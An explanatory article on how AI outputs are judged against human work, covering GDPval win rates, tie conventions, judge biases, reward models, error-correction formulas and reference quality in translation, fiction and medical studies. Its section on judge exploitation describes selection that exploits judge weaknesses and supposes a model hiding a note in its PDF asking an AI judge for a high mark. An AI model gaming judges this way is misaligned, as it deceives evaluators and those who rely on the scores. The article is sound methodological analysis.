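# Scores above the human baseline in judged evaluations: better work or an exploited judge?

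## How AI output is scored against human work

In a judged evaluation, someone compares an AI system's output with a person's work on the same assignment and picks one. Researchers use this method when an assignment has no answer key, since two good legal briefs or nursing care plans can look quite different. The system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In 2026, the leading models scored well above 50 percent against experienced professionals on at least one prominent test of office work, a result with more than one possible explanation.

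OpenAI's GDPval is a test made up of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write up assignments from their own work and supply the finished product. One assignment, shown on the paper's conference poster, is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club sells a secondary "hale club" membership that lets incoming members live on the property while they buy or build a house. The concierge is given a file of notes and a file of screenshots, and has to write a standard operating procedure that takes colleagues through a hale club reservation step by step. It should be a PDF that is easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for both print and screen. A human professional made one such PDF, and OpenAI's GPT-5 made another. An expert in the occupation then reads both,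 picks one and writes down the reasons.

That expert is the judge, a term that covers any person, group of people or AI model whose verdicts produce the score. The professional's PDF is the human reference, which many papers call the human baseline. It is one person's attempt at the task, not necessarily the best a person could make. Each comparison took the experts more than an hour on average. For the published charts, Patwardhan and colleagues drew three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every output, or nearly 2,000 comparisons per model.

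The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the model's output. It is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 20, its win rate is 40 percent if ties count for nothing, 50 percent if each counts as half a win, and 60 percent if they count as wins. All of these conventions are in use. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes GDPval results, lists the win rate and the wins-plus-ties rate separately. The headline figures for GDPval add ties to wins, while Patwardhan and colleagues give a tie the value 0.5 when they calculate how often two judges agree.

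Adding ties to wins also raises the parity score, which is the score that a second, equally skilled human would get against the human reference. When there are no ties, parity is 50 percent. In the example above, where wins and losses balance, it would be 60 percent under the wins-plus-ties rule. The GDPval poster puts its "parity line" at 50 percent for wins plus ties, which is a somewhat low threshold.

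By that measure, the models' scores have risen quickly. In the first round, in September 2025, the experts rated 47.6 percent of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as the human's or better, the highest share of any model. The top model in a later round scored roughly 74 percent, according to the poster. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9 percent for its new GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ties cannot easily explain GPT-5.5's score, because the human reference won only 15.1 percent of its comparisons. The model therefore won more often than it lost unless about 70 percent of them were ties.

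Two precautions are meant to keep irrelevant information from the judge. The first is blinding, in which the judge sees two unlabeled outputs without being told which came from the model. Blinding is seldom perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change style or content, and they concede that experts may still have guessed which output was the model's. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A judge who recognizes the model's work may score it higher or lower for that reason alone.

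The other precaution is to control for the order in which outputs appear. Some judges, including some AI models, favor whichever output comes first or last. If the model's work always appeared in the favored position, it would get wins it had not earned. Testers can randomize the order, so that the bias helps both sides equally, or run every comparison in both orders. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) ran each comparison in both orders with an AI judge. When the judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times, its stated confidence was used to break the tie.

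### What the judge is asked

A judge comparing two outputs can be asked which is better, which they prefer, or which a human wrote. Each question yields a percentage, and the percentages look alike in a chart but measure different things.

Even descriptions of a single benchmark can shift from one question to another. In the conference version of *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues say that experts ranked deliverables by which "better fulfilled the task request". According to the poster, experts indicated which output they "prefer". The answers will often coincide, but they differ when, say, a concierge likes the look of one PDF and fails to notice that it leaves out a step of the reservation. A judge can be wrong about which output is better, whereas a sincere report of preference can hardly be wrong as a report, though the person may come to regret the choice.

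The GDPval experts often weighed structure, style, format and aesthetics along with correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original round and did especially well on document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 scored lower, although it did better on accuracy and following instructions. Whether credit for appearance is a mistake depends on what the assignment was for. The golf club, for example, asked for a branded document that staff could follow easily, so layout was part of the job.

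When judges are asked which output is better and answer correctly, a higher score means better work, however high the score already is. A model that wins 90 percent of such comparisons does better work, relative to the reference, than one that wins 60 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues count it as an advantage of the win rate that it has no "upper limit", because testers can keep replacing the human reference with stronger models. A higher preference score is also good if the aim is to give people what they like.

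In other evaluations, the judge tries to tell which output a human wrote, as in the Turing test. Dou and colleagues used this approach to evaluate user simulators, which are models that write what a human user would write so that developers can test an AI assistant without recruiting people for every trial. They collected 909 real conversations in which people worked with an AI assistant on a math problem or a document. They then showed an AI judge one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked it to find the real one. The ideal result is 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. Accuracy well above 50 percent suggests that the judge can distinguish the simulator from a real user.

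Accuracy well below 50 percent is also a bad sign. Suppose the judge takes the simulator for the real user in 70 percent of cases, so that the simulator wins by a wide margin. A judge who had nothing to go on would be wrong only half the time, so this judge must be picking up a real difference between the conversations and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing each verdict would give a detector that was right 70 percent of the time. So when judges in one Turing test took a language model for the human in 73 percent of cases, the score was already evidence of a mismatch between the model and the people it imitated.

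A change that raises the score on one of these questions can lower it on another. Dou and colleagues found that a model given only basic instructions to play the user wrote messages that were too long and too polite, and that set out all of its reasoning. Real students may type very little, avoid formal notation and push back against the tutor. A teacher asked to pick the better message might well choose the simulator's, even though it is a worse imitation of a student.

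### How verdicts become a training signal

Developers use judges' verdicts to train models as well as to evaluate them, which makes any later score harder to interpret.

Developers start by collecting the same kind of comparison, in which people, or an AI model standing in for them, pick one of two answers to a request, many thousands of times. They then train another model, called the reward model, to predict those picks. It takes a request and an answer and returns a score. In the usual design, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that the judge would prefer one over the other. A difference of zero means an even chance, and a difference of two means a chance of about 88 percent for the answer with the higher score. Developers don't give the reward model a definition of quality, so it learns whatever features of the answers help predict the picks,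 which may include correct reasoning but also length or a confident tone.

Developers then use the reward model in reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model routinely produces answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model's original version, because the reward model's predictions are least reliable for answers unlike those it learned from.

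Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar effect without training the answering model. The model writes *n* answers to one request, and the user sees only the one that a reward model or AI judge rates highest. Patwardhan and colleagues tried this with four answers from GPT-5 and another copy of GPT-5 as the judge, along with a prompt that told the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them for errors. The prompt eliminated black squares that had appeared in more than half of the model's PDFs, and the model's win rate with human experts rose by five percentage points. That looks like a real improvement, since the squares were defects in the documents.

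Selection works just as well on features that do not matter. Suppose every draft of the golf-club procedure is equally useful, three in ten have a handsome cover page, and the judge always favors a cover page. A user who receives one draft gets a cover page 30 percent of the time, but this rises to 76 percent with the judge's favorite of four, because the user then gets a plain document only if all four drafts are plain. Selection makes the documents win more often without making them more useful.

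Researchers call the score being optimized a proxy, and a more trusted measure of the same goal the gold standard. Here the proxy rises while the gold standard does not change. With enough optimization, the gold standard can even fall, which is called overoptimization.

A judge who scores a model may therefore also have helped train it, either directly or through a reward model that learned from similar judges. This could have happened with GDPval. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes an automated grader, a model trained to predict which deliverable experts would prefer. It also reports that further training of an experimental GPT-5 improved that model's GDPval performance. OpenAI does not say what signal was used in that training, and there is no reason to assume that it came from the grader, but readers would need to know the signal to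 interpret the gain.

### Judge exploitation and its neighbors

Judge exploitation means winning favorable verdicts through features that sway the judge without improving what the evaluation is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intended it. The cover page is an example if the evaluation is meant to measure how well staff can carry out a reservation, but it may be a real merit if the evaluation is meant to measure how well the club presents itself. So one has to specify what the evaluation is for before one can diagnose exploitation from the output.

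The definition of exploitation deliberately leaves out intent. A model that hides a note in its PDF asking the AI judge for a high mark is cheating deliberately, which is an especially blatant form of exploitation. In the cover-page example, no person or model tried to fool anybody. The drafts varied, and selection kept the ones that benefited from a weakness in the judge. An investigator who looked only for signs of scheming would miss this kind of exploitation.

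Judges often disagree, which adds noise to the scores. On GDPval's agreement measure, pairs of human experts reached 71 percent. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed additional experts comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23 percent of the new ratings favored the model's work. Such random error can push a score above parity by chance when there are few comparisons, but over many comparisons it pulls the score toward 50 percent. If a model's work is truly better in 80 percent of cases, and the judge gets a random fifth of all cases wrong, the model will win about 68 percent. Exploitation doesn't pull scores toward the middle in this way, because its errors all favor the model. Adding judges with the same weakness would only make the wrong score look more precise, and those judges might agree with one another very well.

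A model can also win because its work is better by the standard that the evaluation is meant to apply. This can happen alongside exploitation. For example, a model's PDF may have clearer instructions than the human's and also a cover page that sways a few judges who would otherwise have chosen the human's version. The human reference may also be weak because the person did worse work than usual. In that case the judge is right that the model's work is better, but the verdict shows little about what professionals can do.

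Neither a score above the human baseline nor commercial success settles whether a model's work is better or its polish swayed the judge. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, OpenAI, 2026) found that larger gains on GDPval go together with faster growth in businesses' use of OpenAI's most capable models. This is consistent with higher scores reflecting better work. But customers are judges too, and if a polished document can sway an expert who spends an hour on the comparison, it can presumably also sway a manager who spends five minutes on it.

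## What a win rate above one half can mean

Suppose a model wins 70 of 100 comparisons with human professionals, with no ties. Its work may be better, the human references may be weak, or the judge may favor something irrelevant to the task. The result may also be due to chance, or to the developer publishing only favorable results. The win rate alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

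Chance is the easiest to deal with, because testers can collect more comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that they need about 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, which is the distance between the true win rate and 50 percent. A test of that size will detect the difference nine times out of ten at the usual 5 percent significance level. A true win rate of 70 percent has a margin of 0.20 and needs about 66 comparisons, while one of 55 percent needs about 1,050. These are best-case numbers because the rule treats every verdict as independent, and three experts who grade the same document provide less information than three who grade different ones.

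Selective reporting is harder for a reader to detect. The model at the top of a ranking is often both good and lucky. In simulations based on a public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the reported winner was truly the best model at most 58 percent of the time. A developer that tests several private variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck in the same way.

A biased judge can produce a high score even with plenty of comparisons and full reporting. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had AI models choose between a person's text and a model's, either advertisements for the same product or abstracts of the same scientific paper. When GPT-4 was the judge, it chose the GPT-4 text for 88 percent of the products and 77 percent of the papers. Research assistants who did not know who had written the texts favored the human's text for products,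 by 138 choices to 59, but GPT-4's for papers, by 167 to 88.

Laurito and colleagues therefore conclude that the AI judges were biased in the product experiment, but leave open whether they were biased in the paper experiment, since GPT-4 may write better abstracts than scientists do. Even the product result isn't conclusive. The human sample was small, and the AI judges could have noticed merits that the human assistants missed, though this seems unlikely when both texts advertise the same item.

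Using a different company's model as the judge would not have exposed the problem. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the later, published version of the experiment, in which five models each judged texts from all five. The AI judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. Żatuchin found no clear sign that models had an extra preference for their own text. The models seem to share a taste for model-written prose, so they would agree with one another's verdicts.

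### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can try to work backward from the win rate to the share of cases in which the model's work was truly better. Call that share *q*, the judge's accuracy *a* and the win rate *w*, and suppose that there are no ties. The model can win a comparison in two ways. Either its work is better and the judge gets it right, which happens in a share *q* × *a* of cases, or the human's work is better and the judge gets it wrong, which happens in a share (1 − *q*) × (1 − *a*). Adding the two gives

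*w* = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*w* + *a* − 1) / (2*a* − 1).

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, derive a more general version of this relation and use it to correct win rates from AI judges. The idea is an old one in epidemiology, where a screening test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the standard remedy, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

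To measure *a*, testers need a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that also have verdicts they trust more than the judge's. "Truly better" then means better according to those verdicts. For Gao and colleagues, it means that an average human expert would prefer the output. The correction can therefore turn an AI judge's win rate into an estimate of the win rate human experts would give, but it doesn't remove the humans' own biases. When human experts are the judges, as in GDPval, testers would need a standard they trust even more.

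If the win rate is 0.70 and the judge is right 80 percent of the time, then *q* = 0.50 / 0.60, or about 0.83. The model did better work in about 83 percent of cases, and the judge's random errors pulled its win rate down toward 50 percent.

If the same judge produces a win rate of 0.85, the formula gives *q* = 0.65 / 0.60, or about 1.08. This is impossible, because the share of cases in which the model does better work can't exceed 1. Even if the model did better work every time, a judge with 80 percent accuracy would pick it only 80 percent of the time.

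Small samples can cause such a result. With 100 comparisons, a model that always did better work would reach 85 wins or more about one time in eight, but with 1,000 comparisons it would almost never reach 850. The calibration set may also be too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case in which one of the judge's two accuracy rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

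If both samples are large, the judge must behave differently on these pairs than on the calibration set. One possible reason is that these pairs are easier. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) compared a cheap AI judge with a stronger model used as the trusted standard. When the judge preferred one answer, it agreed with the stronger model 73.6 percent of the time overall and 82 percent of the time when the two answers differed widely in quality. If the judge's accuracy in the example rose to 95 percent because the model's work was obviously better, *q* would be about 0.89.

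Bias could also explain the same 85 percent. Suppose the model and the human are equally good, each doing better work half the time. If the judge picks the model in 95 percent of the cases where the model did better and in 75 percent of the cases where the human did better, the model still wins 85 percent overall. The win rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is far better than the human or no better.

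Analysts often adjust impossible values to bring them back into range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to an AI classifier, replaces negative results with zero. This is sensible when the excess is small enough to come from chance. When it is large, the unadjusted value is the best available sign that the calibration no longer applies, and readers who see only the adjusted figure will miss it.

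### When the judge's errors favor one side

The biased judge in the last example has two accuracies, one for cases in which the model did better work (*a*<sub>M</sub>) and one for cases in which the human did (*a*<sub>H</sub>). The equation becomes

*w* = *q*·*a*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*<sub>H</sub>).

The false approval rate, 1 − *a*<sub>H</sub>, is how often the judge prefers the model's output when the human's is better. Suppose *a*<sub>M</sub> is 0.9 and *a*<sub>H</sub> is 0.6, so the false approval rate is 40 percent. A model exactly as good as the human then wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65 percent, of comparisons. The table compares this judge with one who is right 80 percent of the time whichever side did better.

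| Model's work truly better | Win rate, judge with equal accuracy (0.8 and 0.8) | Win rate, judge who favors the model (0.9 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 30% | 38% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

A model that does worse work 70 percent of the time still scores 55 percent with the judge that favors it. A score of 80 percent can mean that the model is better in 80 percent of cases if it came from one judge, or in every case if it came from the other.

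Correcting the win rate with a single accuracy figure can increase the error. On evenly matched pairs, the judge who favors the model is right 75 percent of the time overall. Putting *a* = 0.75 and *w* = 0.65 into the simple formula gives *q* = 0.80, which is further from the true value of 0.50 than the raw win rate is. The formula with separate accuracies, *q* = (*w* + *a*<sub>H</sub> − 1) / (*a*<sub>M</sub> + *a*<sub>H</sub> − 1), gives the correct value.

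Real judges show such gaps. In tests on stories and summaries, Gao and colleagues found that Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, agreed with human evaluators 78 percent of the time when they preferred one side's text and 53 percent when they preferred the other's. Presenting the texts in both orders did not remove the gap. Such a gap can come from a difference in quality between the systems rather than a preference for a particular style. Gao and colleagues suggest that when one system is much stronger, a judge easily recognizes its usual wins but often misses the unusual cases in which it does worse. The accuracies thus depend on which systems are compared, as well as on the judge.

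This makes it risky to measure a judge's accuracy once and reuse the figures for other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the two-accuracy formula on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and the human votes were the trusted standard. The correction brought the average error in the win rate close to zero for all six models tested. But the calibration set was drawn at random from the same pool of comparisons as the test set, so the judge's accuracy was unlikely to differ much between the two. The 95 percent confidence intervals were also 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to settle many comparisons with win rates near one half.

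Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly the correction can fail when it uses the same judge accuracies for two models. An AI judge marked biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, as right or wrong. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The judge did little better than guessing on Gemma's answers and much better on Qwen's. It marked each answer separately, but Fiedler notes that the same equation applies to win rates.

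The damage was so large because the formula divides by *a*<sub>M</sub> + *a*<sub>H</sub> − 1, which is zero for a judge who guesses. When both accuracies are 0.8, the divisor is 0.6, and an error of three points in the win rate becomes five points in the corrected figure. When both are 0.55, the divisor is 0.1, and the same error becomes 30 points. Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoids the false assumption, but it requires more human labels, and the corrected figure is still unreliable if the judge can barely tell good work from bad.

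### Separating quality from style

The accuracy formulas describe how often a judge errs. Another model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work on paired comparisons in the 1920s, describes why. It assumes that the judge forms an overall impression of each output and picks the higher one. The impression consists of the output's quality, plus some credit for style, plus a random error. The chance that the model wins is then

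win probability = Φ((quality gap + bias weight × style gap) / noise).

The gaps are the model's value minus the human's, and the bias weight is the credit the judge gives for each unit of style. Noise is the typical size of the random errors. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability: Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(0.5) is about 69 percent and Φ(1) is about 84 percent.

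With the noise set to 1, a model with a quality gap of 0.5 and no style advantage wins 69 percent of the time. A model that is no better than the human wins just as often if its style is worth 0.5 to the judge, and so does a model that is worse by 0.5 if its style is worth 1. Because the quality gap is the difference between the model and the human reference, a weak reference has the same effect as a strong model. Even a perfect correction for the judge's bias would not distinguish between those two cases.

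More comparisons of the same kind don't help separate an output's quality from the judge's bias toward its style. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* for the case in which each output has its own unknown quality and a fixed style. Raising the estimated quality of every output in the favored style and lowering the estimated bias to match leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so the verdicts fit both sets of estimates equally well. When Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many comparisons from real AI judges, the data still contained no information about how much of the result was due to quality and how much to style.

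A tester who treats any link between style and success as bias is assuming that style and quality are unrelated. They may be related, since a model that reasons more carefully may also lay out its work better, and a longer summary may be better because it covers more. Xu and colleagues made this assumption for a set of machine-written summaries where people did give longer ones higher scores, so their adjustment subtracted real quality. The share of the best summaries that their ranking recovered fell from 52 to 43 percent.

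Testers therefore have to vary style independently of quality. They can present the same content in two styles and ask the judge to choose. The quality gap is then zero by design, so the win rate depends only on the bias. If a decorated version of a document beats a plain version of the same text 69 percent of the time, the style is worth 0.5 to this judge. If a model with that style advantage beats the human 84 percent of the time, the total gap is 1, which leaves 0.5 for quality. Without the bias, the model would win about 69 percent of the time. If it had won only 69 percent of the time with the bias, the quality gap would be zero.

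Experiments of this kind have found large effects. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on average over 30 pairs, which is close to an even split for such a small sample. The human figure gives some idea of how much the formatting helps a reader. The bias also varies between judges. Among the fifteen AI judges that Xu and colleagues tested, several cheap ones strongly favored elaborate wording, while most of the strongest showed little such preference, so testers need to measure the bias of the judge they use.

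### Ties and the 50 percent line

Counting ties as wins, as GDPval's headline figures do, puts parity above 50 percent by an amount that depends on how often ties occur. If two equally skilled people tie in a share *t* of comparisons, each wins half of the rest, or (1 − *t*)/2. Adding the ties gives

parity = (1 + *t*)/2.

If ties count as wins, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 55 percent when 10 percent of comparisons are ties, and 65 percent when 30 percent are. A model that wins 30 comparisons in 100, ties 30 and loses 40 scores 60 percent, even though it lost more often than it won. Counting each tie as half a win, as Sood does, keeps parity at 50 percent however many ties there are.

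The tie rate depends heavily on how testers collect the verdicts. In an experiment reported in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge produced ties in 66.5 percent of pairs when it scored the two answers separately and in 3.9 percent when it compared them directly. Under a "wins or ties" rule, a model that won as often as it lost would score about 83 percent with the first method and 52 percent with the second. In 3,662 pairs, separate scoring gave a tie although the trusted standard favored one answer, and direct comparison usually picked that answer. A judge who overlooks differences can thus raise a "wins or ties" score without favoring the model.

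The tie rate in the parity formula should come from comparisons between two skilled humans. The tie rate between a model and a human is a rough substitute, because the rate changes with how much the competitors differ. In Sood's data, the judge tied 12 of 14 comparisons between near-identical systems, but only 2 of 20 when one system was deliberately unhelpful.

The parity line, adjusted for ties, shows where an equally skilled human would score, but it can't show whether a model exploited the judge. If a model's work is worse than the human's by 1 on the scale used above, an unbiased judge would pick it about 16 percent of the time. If training gives the model a style worth 0.7 to a biased judge, its win rate rises to about 38 percent. More than half of its wins then depend on the judge's bias, but anyone who investigates only scores above 50 percent will miss it. A model that is better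 than the human by 1 wins 84 percent of the time without exploiting the judge's bias.

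## How the choice of human reference and grader changes the result

Whether a model beats the human baseline depends on who produced the baseline and who judged the work. Testers choose both, and a different choice can reverse the result for the same outputs. Machine translation has a long record of such reversals. Since 2006, researchers have run a regular evaluation campaign called WMT, in which people score translations from competing systems. The organizers also enter human translations as if they came from another system.

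### Crowd workers and professional translators

In the 2020 campaign, crowd workers scored English translations of Chinese news articles. A human translator's entry came last among the nine that researchers later re-examined. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues gave the same translations to professional translators, who ranked that human second and another human first.

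WMT's crowd workers scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference translation. The professionals compared it with the Chinese original and marked up to five errors, noting the type and severity of each. A major error added 5 penalty points, most minor errors added 1, and a segment too garbled to analyze received 25. The two human translators averaged 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points per segment, and the best machine averaged 5.03.

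Accuracy errors accounted for about three-quarters of the gap between the best human and the best machine, and fluency errors for most of the rest. A smooth English sentence that gets the original slightly wrong looks fine to someone who can't read the original, so judges who go by how the English reads would miss much of the gap.

Freitag and colleagues also had new crowd workers and a second group of professionals use the same seven-point scale, so we can compare the judges with the method held fixed. The table shows where each group ranked the human translations among the ten entries for each language pair.

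| Judges and method | English to German (three human translations) | Chinese to English (two human translations) |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT 2020 judges, 0–100 scores | 1st, 4th, 10th | 9th of 9 (only one scored) |
| Crowd workers, seven-point scale | 1st, 2nd, 5th | 2nd, 7th |
| Professionals, seven-point scale | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |
| Professionals, error marking | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 1st, 2nd |

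The two groups of professionals had no members in common and used different methods, yet both ranked every human translation above every machine's. The crowd workers did not, even when they used the professionals' scale. Expertise is the most likely reason, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate it, because three professionals rated each segment and only one crowd worker did.

The crowd workers also saw much smaller differences between the entries. Their average scores for English-to-German ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16. When judges can barely tell the entries apart, a slight preference for one kind of prose is enough to decide the ranking.

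The choice of translator also mattered. WMT's English-to-German judges, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked the three human translations first, fourth and tenth. A developer could have reported that all seven machines beat the human by using the tenth as the reference, or that none did by using the first.

### When the reference is weak

A few years later, machines outranked the human reference even under the error-marking method. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed the WMT campaigns that used this method from 2022 to 2024. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. For English to German, WMT had two human references in 2024, which came sixth and ninth out of 19, so the systems in seventh and eighth place ranked above one reference and below the other.

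Better machines surely explain part of this change, since language models can now match or exceed human translators on standard tests. But some of the human references were also poor. In 2023, human translations ranked first for English to German and Hebrew to English, while the Chinese-to-English reference ranked twelfth out of 16. A bad batch of human translations seems more likely to explain that result than machines overtaking people a year early in that one language pair.

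Across the three years, the annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. Some references misnamed a person or place, and others added material or left parts of the original untranslated. A high error rate alone doesn't make a reference weak. The English-to-Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86 percent of its segments and still ranked first, while the English-to-Spanish reference of 2024 had errors in only 19 percent and ranked eighth. Annotators, guidelines and texts differ between campaigns, so a reference's error rate means little without the error rates of its competitors.

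A reference can be weak even when it is an organization's official version. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), experts marked errors in five English translations of texts from each of 33 companies, and the official translation did worst. It lost points especially for style, meaning English that is unnatural but understandable. The language models also had an advantage because their instructions included specifications for the translation. The models beat only the human work that these companies had accepted, which may be well below what a good translator with the same specifications could produce.

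A bad reference distorts scores in another way when the judge uses it as an answer key. Many automatic translation metrics score a machine's output by comparing it with a human translation. Kim and colleagues added one kind of error at a time to human translations and checked whether the metrics scored the same machine output lower against the altered version, as they should. When the error was a wrong name, such as Pablo Picasso's in place of a lesser-known painter's, two older metrics scored the output higher against the altered version in 95 and 98 percent of cases. Two of the best recent metrics did so in 23 and 27 percent. In a ranking of nine translation systems, the wrong names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

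### Readers with and without literary training

Judges of fiction have no original to check the text against, as judges of translation do, and trained readers often want different things from fiction than other people do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty (2025) compared the two groups of readers in a preregistered experiment. Writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs and three AI systems, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them, judging how well each captured the author's style and, separately, how good the writing was.

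When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the 28 MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. General readers with a college education did not share that preference, so the result for the same outputs depended on which group judged them.

Fine-tuning a model, here by training it further on one author's books, changed the verdict of the MFA-trained experts. Both they and the general readers now preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin. This suggests the experts had not simply been hostile to machine-written fiction, at least when they couldn't identify it.

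One explanation is that fine-tuning improved the prose, and another is that it removed the habits that make text recognizable as AI-written. AI-detection software flagged 97 percent of the passages from prompted models and only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned ones, and trained readers may have been noticing some of the same habits. The two explanations overlap because a stock phrase that readers recognize as AI-written is often also bad writing, so a reader who marks it down may be judging quality correctly.

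The human reference also limits what the result means. The fine-tuned models beat trained writers imitating a famous author, which doesn't show that they could beat the author. Imitating an author in short passages may also suit a model that has learned from the author's books, and it is a quite different skill from planning an original novel.

### Physicians' answers and chatbots' answers

In medicine, the answer a reader prefers can be worse for the patient. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 questions from Reddit that a verified physician had already answered. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without being told which was which, and they preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6 percent of the 585 comparisons. They rated 78.5 percent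 of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22.1 percent of the physicians'.

The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. The extra length could have made the chatbot's answers more useful, for instance by covering warning signs that a hurried doctor left out, or it could have made them look thorough regardless of what they contained. The judges rated overall quality and empathy but did not check accuracy separately, so we can't tell from their ratings which it was.

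The human reference was also unusual. These physicians were volunteers answering strangers on a public forum, with no medical records and no appointment to prepare for. A doctor who writes to a regular patient has more information and more reason to be careful. The chatbot beat brief forum replies, but the result might have been different if it had been compared with what doctors write in their own practices.

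A later experiment, reported in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), did check accuracy. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had physicians sort AI answers to medical questions into more and less accurate ones, then showed 300 members of the public answers from both groups alongside answers doctors had written on a health website. The participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from AI. They rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors', but rated the inaccurate ones about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors', and said they were inclined to follow the inaccurate advice.

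Scored by these participants' preferences, the inaccurate AI answers would have nearly matched the physicians' answers. Ayers and colleagues used health professionals as graders, who should catch more errors, so the finding doesn't directly apply to their result. But it does show that patients' preferences can't substitute for checking the medical content.

### GDPval's professionals

In GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, experienced professionals produced the references and other professionals in the same occupation judged them, so the most obvious objections to the crowd-worker and forum studies don't apply.

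Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. From each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is at least 60 percent digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. The professionals who wrote the assignments needed at least four years' experience and went through a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one applicant in ten was accepted. At least three people reviewed each assignment, partly to check that someone else in the occupation could complete it from the files provided. The average assignment takes a professional about seven hours.

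In GDPval, the same person writes the assignment and supplies the reference. This probably makes the reference stronger, because someone who has done the job knows what a good result looks like and which details matter. GDPval's references are therefore less likely to be weak than a quick reply on Reddit.

The judges were also experts, but their 71 percent agreement has to be compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. If the judges err independently and equally often, and ties are ignored, 71 percent agreement means each judge is right about 82 percent of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.71.

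But agreement rises when one side nearly always wins. If two judges each independently picked the human's work 88 percent of the time without looking at the files, they would agree in 79 percent of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the least capable models, whose work is easier to distinguish from a professional's. The overall 71 percent agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how well judges can separate a strong model from a strong human.

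OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. It did worse on the output of OpenAI's own most capable models. The grader is based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favor their own answers and still recommend using human experts.

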